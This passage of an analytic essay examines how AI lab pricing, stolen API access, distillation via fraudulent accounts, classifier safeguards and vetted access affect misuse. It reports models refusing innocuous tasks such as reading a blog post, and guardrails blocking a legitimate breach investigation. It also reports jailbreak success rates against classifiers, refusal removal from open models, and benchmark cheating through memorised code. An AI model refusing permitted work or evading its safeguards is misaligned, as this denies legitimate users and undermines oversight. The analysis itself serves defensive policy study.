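In the newest result, from December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Mythos, which Anthropic released in June. AISI tested them on three new simulated networks with stronger security. On one, where every machine ran real-time antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot had said that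 it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

These tests give rough values of r. The last column applies the formula to 100 lost runs, keeping d at 0.8.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Task | Success rates | r | Runs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Best US models, July | Run any code through a Chrome flaw | 0 of 41, 20 of 41 | 0 | 100 |
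| Kimi K3 | Best US models, July | 32-step network attack | 1 of 10, 6 or 7 of 10 | 0.14–0.17 | 87–89 |
| GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, April | Complete Chrome exploit | 50 of 410, 56 of 410 | 0.89 | 29 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, June | Network with antivirus | 3 of 10, 2 of 10 | 1.5 | −20 |

The negative number in the last row means misuse would rise, but ten runs per model are too few to rely on that finding. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had succeeded one fewer time, it would have tied with Mythos 5, and the result would have been 20 runs prevented.

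The rows also don't form a trend, because the first two compare an open model with the best closed models of the same month, while the others compare one with closed models that were several months old. The first two rows better fit a lab that raises the price of its newest model, and the last two better fit a lab that raises the price of a model from half a year ago.

Estimates of the lag vary. Crosley reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Barry got a longer estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since July.

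Benchmarks may also overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 in one test of finding flaws, and found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear which way this biases r.

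All these figures concern hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other capabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the same model four months behind on cyber tasks and about six months behind overall. It also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than American models, but this test measured willingness and detail, not accuracy.

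### Saxe's argument about monitoring

Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight access mattered more than access to restricted frontier models. His argument is mainly about secrecy. Attackers who used a closed model had to keep opening fake accounts and find ways around its refusals. Even if they succeeded, the provider kept logs that could reveal their methods and targets to anyone who later discovered the attack. Saxe believes this risk had kept many attackers from making full use of AI.

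GLM-5.2 removed the risk, because an attacker can run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Meanwhile, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from most defenders, even though Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic monitored around the clock. Saxe wanted labs to get their best models to defenders quickly, even if some attackers obtained them too.

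For pricing, the argument means that a diverted user takes more than revenue away from the lab. Suppose the lab's monitoring would have stopped a share q of the lost runs before they did any harm, and nobody monitors the substitute. Then

misuse prevented = misuse lost by the lab × (1 − q − d r)

In the earlier example, d r was 0.72 and the price rise prevented 28 of the 100 runs. If monitoring would have stopped 20 runs anyway, the price rise prevents only 8 more. If monitoring would have stopped 28, the price rise prevents no more, and if it would have stopped more than 28, the price rise increases harm by moving attackers to a model the lab can't monitor. No lab has published q, the share of runs its monitoring stops. Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage group on its own service, but only after the group had broken into several organisations.

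Running a model privately costs money. Crosley reports that Anthropic had a team remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, which took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost $4,400, or $2 per GPU hour. At that rate, eight GPUs cost $16 an hour, so a private run longer than about three hours costs more than AISI's $46. Few attackers would have to pay to remove the refusals themselves, because several developers published versions without them within days of the release. A reader replying to Saxe wondered why criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's models sooner, and guessed that large models were hard to set up and that commercial hosts monitored their customers.

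In June, the test results did not support Saxe's title. Saxe cited reports that GLM-5.2 was as good as, or nearly as good as, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 21% on the Chrome benchmark, which awards partial credit, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had also stalled a third of the way through AISI's network attack. An attacker with access to Mythos Preview could have done things that no downloadable model could do.

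The argument looks stronger since the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the end of November, anyone could download a model about as good at attacking networks as June's best closed model. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, then at a success rate of 3 in 10, each success costs about $140. For attacks of that difficulty, a lab's price now has little influence on a misuser who can switch.

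Evidence of actual attacks is thinner. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By the end of the month, after a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October", he was reconsidering (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Neither observation is strong evidence. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, so a wave of disclosures needn't come from attackers, and if Saxe is right about secrecy, attacks with a privately run model would be hard to attribute.

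Saxe's complaint about defenders is only partly fair. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were public, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 today can't exploit the flaws they fixed in those months. But defenders outside such programmes sometimes depend on open models. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems, the American models' guardrails blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, Axios reports.

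## When the user is not the one who pays

The revenue rule assumes that whoever decides how much of a model to use also pays the listed price. That assumption fails when someone steals an API key, the secret code a provider uses to identify which account to bill, because the thief decides how many tokens to use and the account's owner gets the bill. The link between the listed price and use is also weak when someone buys in bulk through fake accounts or unofficial resellers, because the user may then pay a different price from the one the lab charges.

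### Stolen access and its resale

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over stolen access to AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the network, which the company calls Storm-2139. The network used accounts belonging to other people. Some members built tools for abusing the services, and others supplied the tools to customers, often at several levels of service and price. The customers made images that broke Microsoft's rules, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

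A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer suspects to the police. It did not announce what the victims owed or what the customers had paid.

Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, later found thefts of LLM access that cost a victim more than $100,000 in a single day and as much as $1 million before the victim cut off access. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes a reseller that ran up almost $1 million on a company's account while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use.

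An honest reseller would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover that bill, but this one could profit from far fewer because the bill went to the victim. If it had 1,000 subscribers for one month, it collected $60,000, or six cents for every dollar on the victim's bill. Its customers paid a flat monthly fee, like subscribers to a lab's own monthly plans, so they had no reason to use less when the listed API price went up.

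Business Standard (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes from a victim's account in May 2026. A lab looking at its sales figures could mistake theft on this scale for a sudden rise in legitimate demand. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never used the AI services before the thief switched them on.

Most stolen use may not be dangerous. When the security company Sysdig examined captured prompts in 2024, about 95% were for roleplay (*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*). But another security company, Bitsight, found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on their forums (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

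### A price rise on a stolen account

Suppose a reseller has stolen access to the account of a company that doesn't otherwise use the model. The lab's listed price averages $10 per million tokens. The reseller charges $2, and at that price its customers want 3 billion tokens a month. The lab then doubles its price to $20, while the reseller keeps charging $2. The effect of the increase depends on whether the victim has set a monthly spending cap.

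| Victim's cap | Stolen tokens, before and after | Victim's bill, before and after | Reseller's income, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 billion, 3 billion | $30,000, $60,000 | $6,000, $6,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 billion, 2.5 billion | $30,000, $50,000 | $6,000, $5,000 |
| $20,000 | 2 billion, 1 billion | $20,000, $20,000 | $4,000, $2,000 |

The user does not respond to the price, with or without a spending cap. Without a cap, the price rise doubles the bill and prevents no use. With a $20,000 cap, stolen use halves and the bill stays the same, as it would for a customer with a fixed budget.

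Even the fall in the bottom row could be temporary. If the reseller finds a second account with the same cap, its customers will get the missing billion tokens, at a cost of $20,000 to another company.

The lab may not keep the money. If it refunds the uncapped victim after the price rise, it gives up $60,000 of revenue and is left with a loss of $9,000, the cost of processing 3 billion tokens at $3 per million. A victim that also used the account for its own work might leave. If it had been spending $5,000 a month, the lab would lose another $60,000 of revenue over the following year. Revenue would rise and then fall, with no change in misuse.

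Refunds may not be common, though. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that victims have very little recourse to recover the money and that the cost can bankrupt a small business. If the lab gives no refund and the victim can pay, a price rise increases what the lab earns from the theft.

### How a higher price can encourage theft

In the example, the reseller's discount grows from 80% to 90% when the lab doubles its price. The larger discount will tempt some of the lab's paying customers. If the lab sells a trillion tokens a month and one token in a thousand moves to stolen access, resellers need another billion tokens a month, and thieves have to find accounts to supply them.

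The reseller could instead raise its own price, but would only do so if that brought in more money than staying at $2. So without a cap, the lab's price rise can't leave the reseller worse off and will probably leave it better off, in which case each stolen key is worth more. A cap that binds can reverse this, as in the bottom row of the table, because the same key now buys fewer tokens.

Some evidence supports this mechanism. Unit 42 attributes the grey market in AI access to soaring token costs and labs' regional restrictions. But nobody seems to have measured how much theft increases when a lab raises its price, and price is clearly not the only influence. Google saw the resale market grow even though average token prices on OpenRouter fell steeply during 2026. A key's value also depends on how many tokens buyers want, and software agents use a great many. According to Muncaster, Google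 expects criminals to favour this kind of theft over hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

People who buy cheap access to a model often get a worse one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 of the models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether they were the model advertised. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark when bought from Google, but only about 37% when bought from the resellers.

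At those success rates, an 80% discount on tokens makes a correct answer only about 55% cheaper. A criminal who pays for a frontier model's hacking ability may likewise get something much weaker. The study covered services popular with researchers and did not establish that those services used stolen keys, so criminal resellers could be better or worse.

### Whether bigger bills expose thieves

A higher price could also shorten thefts, because the victim's bill grows faster. Suppose a company gets an alert when its spending reaches $10,000. A thief who uses $100,000 of tokens a day sets off the alert after 2.4 hours. If the same tokens cost twice as much, the alert comes after 1.2 hours and the thief gets half as many. But if the company looks only at its monthly invoice, the thief gets as many tokens as before and the invoice is twice as large, which may persuade the company to set a spending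 cap.

The evidence for faster detection is weak. In 2024 Sysdig estimated that theft could cost a victim over $46,000 a day with a Claude 2 model and two or three times as much with the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. One attack that year left a victim owing $30,000 after three hours, according to MSSP Alert. Two years later, some victims were still losing around $1 million before anyone stopped the thief. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no limit on tokens and bill at intervals, so a victim may learn of the theft only after the thief has used a huge number of tokens.

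These cases probably exaggerate the problem. Companies call in investigators after expensive thefts, so investigators would rarely hear about a theft that a spending cap stopped at $500. Larger bills may have made small, short thefts more common without anyone recording the change.

Google and Unit 42 both recommend spending caps. There seem to be no published figures on how many API customers have set them, or on how much less thieves take from those who have. Unit 42 warns that a thief who controls an account with enough permissions can remove the cap. Honest customers may also raise their caps when the price goes up. A company that normally spends $15,000 a month under a $20,000 cap would need $30,000 for the same work at double the price, so it would have to raise the cap or cut back. If it doubles the cap to $40,000, a thief can use as many tokens as before.

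A lab can get the benefit of caps without raising its price. In the example, a $20,000 cap at the old price reduces stolen use from 3 billion tokens to 2 billion, while doubling the price without a cap doesn't reduce it at all. The lab could make a cap the default and let customers who need more ask for a higher one.

### Bulk use through fraudulent accounts

A fraudulent account misrepresents who is using the model, but someone may still be paying for the usage. The largest known cases involve distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's output. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

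Anthropic has since reported larger campaigns. According to Lawfare, it told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September it announced that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

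The table adds a rough cost for each campaign, based on 2,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per exchange. At the current Claude Opus 5.5 rates of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, each exchange costs 3 cents. The real cost could be several times higher, because agents often send much longer inputs.

| Developer | When | Exchanges | Cost at 3 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
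| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | $390,000 |
| Alibaba | April 22 – June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | $864,000 |
| Alibaba | May – July 2026 | 151 million | $4.5 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these developers could not have bought it openly at any price, and a discount may not have been why they went to resellers. They used commercial services that resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once, and its traffic included requests from unrelated customers.

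It isn't clear how much of this use Anthropic was paid for. It found that accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods, which suggests that at least some of them paid. But it also found that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, groups that companies often give free or discounted credits. In response, Anthropic strengthened identity checks on those routes, built tools to detect coordinated accounts, and shared what it knew with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. It was also working on ways to make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for ordinary customers.

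Closing paid accounts reduces revenue whatever the price. At 3 cents an exchange, the later Alibaba campaign would have brought in about $1.5 million a month. A lab that closed such accounts in the same month as it raised prices could mistake the lost revenue for evidence of elastic demand.

### Rival developers and direct harm

A rival developer needs many answers, and its model probably learns a little less from each extra one. Tokens may also be a large part of the cost of collecting them. A higher price could therefore make the developer collect fewer answers or switch to another lab's model, if its reseller passes on the increase.

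Given the amounts involved, higher prices seem unlikely to reduce distillation much. Doubling the price would have added $4,500 to DeepSeek's estimated cost and $4.5 million to Alibaba's, and Anthropic describes distillation as far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The only reaction Anthropic reports is to quality. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

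Extraction also does its harm later and outside the lab's API, when the rival releases a model with the copied abilities. Most of the extraction requests may be for ordinary coding or reasoning, so they add little to misuse volume. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, although it also has a commercial reason to object to copying. If the rival's model is open-weight, users can switch to it when the lab raises its price, which limits how much the increase can reduce misuse.

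Someone who wants to cause harm directly doesn't need millions of sample answers and can stop after one success. With stolen access, an attacker can ignore the lab's price even if tokens would otherwise make up most of the full price. The smart-contract scan with the 6% profit margin found flaws worth $3,694. If a thief could run it through a $60 subscription to stolen access, the profit would be $3,634, even if the lab doubled its price.

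## When safeguards are sold as part of the model

Higher prices don't deter someone who steals tokens, but safeguards can block a harmful request no matter who is paying for it. Anthropic uses safeguards and limits on who may buy, rather than prices, to keep the most dangerous abilities of its strongest models from the general public.

### One model at one price

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers check its requests for misuse, and at launch a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the requests they flagged. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

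Both models had the same listed price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors the same way, as one underlying model at one price. The table gives prices in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Release in 2026 | General use | Restricted | Listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | None | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 |
| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
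| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

Fable and Mythos customers have different access to dangerous capabilities because of safeguards and eligibility, not price, so a hacker can't get Mythos by paying more than Fable customers do.

The price of the restricted model has also fallen by 68% since April, while the model has become better at hacking. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had relied on price to keep these skills from attackers, the price barrier would now be lowest for the most capable version.

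### What a token buys

The revenue rule treats every token as the same good, but on Fable a token's value depends on the request. A customer who asks Fable 5.2 to repair a database gets the model's full ability for $40 per million output tokens. If the customer asks for a working exploit instead, they get a refusal or an answer from Opus 4.8, which costs $25 per million. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the switch is automatic in the company's apps, while API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

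In the formula for cost per success, safeguards reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. In Anthropic's tests before the June launch, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks with its classifiers on, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers.

Ordinary customers lose a little as well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards cause the difference and both versions use the same number of tokens, a Fable customer pays about 9% more per completed task than a Mythos customer at the same listed price. For 5.2, the gap on a test of scientific work was only 0.7 percentage points.

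### How safeguards raise the full price

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests how large the effect on misusers can be. The company generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts, which are designed to get past a model's safety training. Of these, 86% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them.

If tokens were the only cost and the attempts were independent, the cost per success would be 19.5 times as high. A lab charging $8 per million input tokens would have to charge every customer $156 to get the same increase from price alone.

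Safeguards also affect the parts of the full price that a lab can't change through its token prices. Suppose each attempt costs $1 in tokens and $19 of the user's time. Without classifiers, a success costs $23.26 on average. Doubling the token price raises that to $24.42, while adding classifiers raises it to about $455, because more attempts fail and each failure wastes time as well as tokens. If each failure also carries a 10% chance of a ban that costs the user $100, the roughly 22 failures per success add $217.

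Real attackers probably face a smaller increase than this. Someone who finds a method that works can reuse it until the lab notices, so they bear much of the cost once instead of with every success. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every such method. Its stated goal for Fable 5 is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. That should work well against a criminal who needs thousands of successes, but less well against a group that needs only one and can spend months trying.

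A jailbreak can also make the model perform worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two evasion methods lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore pay full price for less accurate answers.

### More tokens for fewer successes

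Since safeguards raise the cost per success, a lab can apply the revenue rule to successes instead of tokens. Misusers' total spending equals the cost per success times the number of successes. If their demand for successes is inelastic, they will spend more after the lab adds safeguards, and the extra money will go on failed attempts.

The next table uses the 19.5-fold increase and assumes that tokens are the only cost, that every attempt uses the same number of tokens, and that the lab charges for failed attempts.

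| Elasticity of demand for successes | Change in successes | Misusers' token use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −77% | 4.4 times |
| −1 | −95% | The same |
| −1.5 | −99% | 0.23 times |

In the top row, misusers buy more than four times as many tokens but get less than a quarter of the results. Misuse volume, which counts only the tokens that provide dangerous help, falls by 77%. If misusers initially accounted for 0.1% of the lab's sales, their extra spending raises total revenue by about 0.3%. In the middle row, revenue doesn't change, although successes fall by 95%.

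How much a lab earns from failed attempts depends on its billing rules. Anthropic used to charge nothing for a request that it refused before producing any output. Under the current rules, described in its *Refusals and fallback*, it charges for such refusals when they concern biology, the development of frontier AI models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Refusals over cybersecurity remain free because Anthropic bills only in categories where it measures few wrongful refusals.

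### Shifting the demand curve

A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price if nothing else changed. When a lab raises its price, customers move along the curve. Adding a safeguard shifts the whole curve, because it changes the product and therefore how much customers buy at any given price.

With a constant elasticity e, demand can be written as

Q = A × P^e

where A measures how much customers want the product in its present form. A price rise changes P and a safeguard changes A. If the lab multiplies its price by k in the same month as a safeguard multiplies A by m, then

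new volume / old volume = m × k^e

new revenue / old revenue = m × k^(1+e)

Suppose the price rises by 10% (k = 1.1) while a new filter cuts legitimate use by 5% (m = 0.95, ignoring the tiny share of misuse). The last column shows the elasticity a manager would calculate if they attributed the whole change to price.

| True elasticity | Revenue change without the filter | Revenue change with it | Apparent elasticity |
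|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0% | +4.5% | −0.54 |
| −0.5 | +4.9% | −0.4% | −1.04 |
| −1.2 | −1.9% | −6.8% | −1.74 |

In the middle row, demand is clearly inelastic, but revenue falls, so the manager would conclude that it is elastic. In the top row, customers don't respond to price at all. The manager can still correctly infer from the 4.5% rise in revenue that volume fell by 5%, but the same figures would also fit a lab with no new filter and an elasticity of −0.54. The accounts give one equation with two unknowns, e and m, so even perfectly precise accounts can't determine both.

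The error in the apparent elasticity is ln m / ln k, so it depends on the size of the price change. The same filter produces an error of 0.54 when the price rises 10% and 0.07 when the price doubles. These figures don't measure how much misuse the filter stopped.

### Safeguard changes at real launches

Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 in September 2026 changed several things at once. The model was better, and reading text from the cache cost 75% less. Anthropic estimated that this price cut would lower the cost of a typical workload by about 25% and of some agent-heavy work by about 45%. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some business customers could also use the model without the 30-day data retention that Anthropic had required for Fable 5.

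Suppose token sales then rose by 40% (an invented figure). If the lab attributed the whole rise to a 25% lower price, it would estimate an elasticity of about −1.2. But if the looser safeguards alone would have raised sales by 10%, the elasticity is about −0.8, even before allowing for the better model and the new data rules. Whether the lab should conclude that demand is elastic would therefore depend on how much the looser safeguards raised sales, which it hadn't measured.

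The 60% figure is also hard to interpret as a change in safety. Anthropic says it partly reflects a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not build exploits for them. Attackers look for vulnerabilities too, so some of the interruptions that disappeared may have been slowing them down.

A month earlier, Anthropic had provided a much cleaner test when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, making reroutings much rarer, without changing the token price. The update reached Anthropic's own platforms first and was due to reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services later. During that gap, Anthropic could compare sales on platforms with and without the new classifier, and so estimate m separately from e. The estimate would cover people with questions about lab results far better than people with harmful aims, because the new classifier was supposed to keep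 blocking people with harmful aims.

### What classifiers cost

Early classifiers were expensive to run. In tests of Anthropic's first prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In a public trial in February 2025, that version withstood five days of attacks before four people got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

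Cunningham and colleagues later compared four safeguard designs, all aimed at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their comparison, a serious weakness is a method that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, original = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
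|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design greatly reduces computing costs because it runs a simple check on calculations the model has already made and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Anthropic puts the design's total cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

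The table makes the improvement in security look more certain than it is. If the last design were no better than the original, testers would still have found one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the original type of system in the table, and two of the other designs had lower refusal rates.

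Fable 5's safeguards cover much more than weapons, and some users found them too strict at launch. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complaining that the model refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the model in more than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

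### Paying for safeguards with a price rise

Elasticity is useful if a lab wants to raise its price to pay for safeguards. The lab from earlier examples sells a trillion tokens a month at $10 per million and spends $3 per million to process them, or $3 million a month. Classifiers that add 23.7% to that bill would cost $711,000 a month, and classifiers that add 1% would cost $30,000.

Profit is (P − c)Q, where c is the cost of processing a token. Differentiating it gives

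dProfit/dP = Q[1 + e(P − c)/P]

A small price rise increases profit if e is closer to zero than −P/(P − c), which is −1.43 for this lab. The revenue rule gives the wrong threshold for profit. At an elasticity of −1.1, a price rise reduces revenue slightly but still increases profit, because the lab processes fewer tokens and its costs fall by more than its revenue. The table shows how large a rise would restore the profit the lab made before adding classifiers.

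| Elasticity | Classifiers that add 23.7% | Classifiers that add 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11% | 0.5% |
| −1.1 | 33% | 1.3% |
| −1.5 | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |

For the newer classifiers, the required rise is so small that most labs could absorb the cost without changing their prices.

Safeguards may cost a lab far more in lost business than in computing. If a filter drives away 5% of legitimate use, this lab loses $500,000 of revenue a month and $350,000 of profit, more than ten times the cost of running the newer classifiers. The lab also earns less from customers who stay when a cheaper model answers them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. If 5% of tokens moved to the cheaper model, revenue would fall by 2.5%, or $250,000 a month, though the cheaper model presumably also costs less to run.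 A lab that wants to pay for strong safeguards may therefore gain more by making them precise than by raising its price.

### Who would pay to remove them

Some legitimate customers would surely pay extra for a version without safeguards. How much depends on how often the safeguards reroute their requests to a fallback model. If an answer from the fallback model is worth half as much as one from the main model, a software company with 5% of its requests rerouted would pay about 3% more to avoid this, while a security firm with 60% rerouted would pay about 43% more.

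A misuser might pay far more than either legitimate customer. If removing the classifiers raises the chance of success from 4.4% to 86%, a misuser whose only cost is tokens would break even at 19.5 times the listed price. If the lab sold the unguarded version to anyone at double the price, both legitimate customers would stay with the guarded version and the misuser would upgrade. Raising the premium would increase misusers' share of the unguarded version's buyers, at least until it exceeded what misusers could afford.

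Attackers who can use Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out a successful network attack for about $140 have no reason to pay a lab $1,000 for one. The attackers most willing to pay the premium would be those who need something no downloadable model can do, and a lab has the most reason to keep its unguarded model from those attackers.

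## When the lab chooses who may buy

Labs sell versions of their models with fewer safeguards, but only to customers they have checked, which is called vetted access. OpenAI tells security teams that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. Once a lab picks its buyers, the price affects only how much the approved customers use.

### Who could use Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began on April 7 by giving Mythos Preview only to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The recipients were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs.

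Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period, so they would pay the listed price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens only afterwards. Split evenly among 50 organisations, the credits would be worth $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens. A partner that used only its credits had a fixed budget, so a higher price would have given it fewer tokens without bringing Anthropic any cash.

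Anthropic added organisations to the list before the price fell. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on June 2, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The additions brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A week later Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to the same organisations at $10 and $50.

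| 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model | Listed price |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | $25 / $125, after credits |
| June 2 | About 200 organisations | $25 / $125, after credits |
| June 9 | The same organisations | $10 / $50 |
| June 12 | No customers | $10 / $50 |
| June 26 | Some US organisations | $10 / $50 |
| October 6 | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks | $10 / $50 |
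| November | Vetted security professionals and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

An elasticity estimated from the June changes would be badly wrong, because the number of organisations rose from 50 to 200 while the price fell by 60%. Suppose every organisation used the same number of tokens whatever the price. Volume would still quadruple, and the formula for large price changes would give an elasticity of ln 4 / ln 0.4, or about −1.5, even though no organisation had responded to the price.

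In April, individuals could not buy access at any price, but by October they too could apply for it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, and a volunteer who maintains free software can apply for the lowest with a photo ID and an ordinary paid plan. According to Anthropic, subscribers on the cheapest plan pay for Mythos through usage credits, while those on the larger Max plans can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable together.

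If the vetting works, a falling price makes sense for safety, because nearly all the buyers are defenders and a higher price would mostly make them search less code.

### What the labs check

OpenAI started vetting customers for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in a pilot described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red.

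| Level | Who may apply | Main checks | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of security work, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also staff background checks and proof of past testing work | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits |
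| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key | Malware analysis, code review, incident response |
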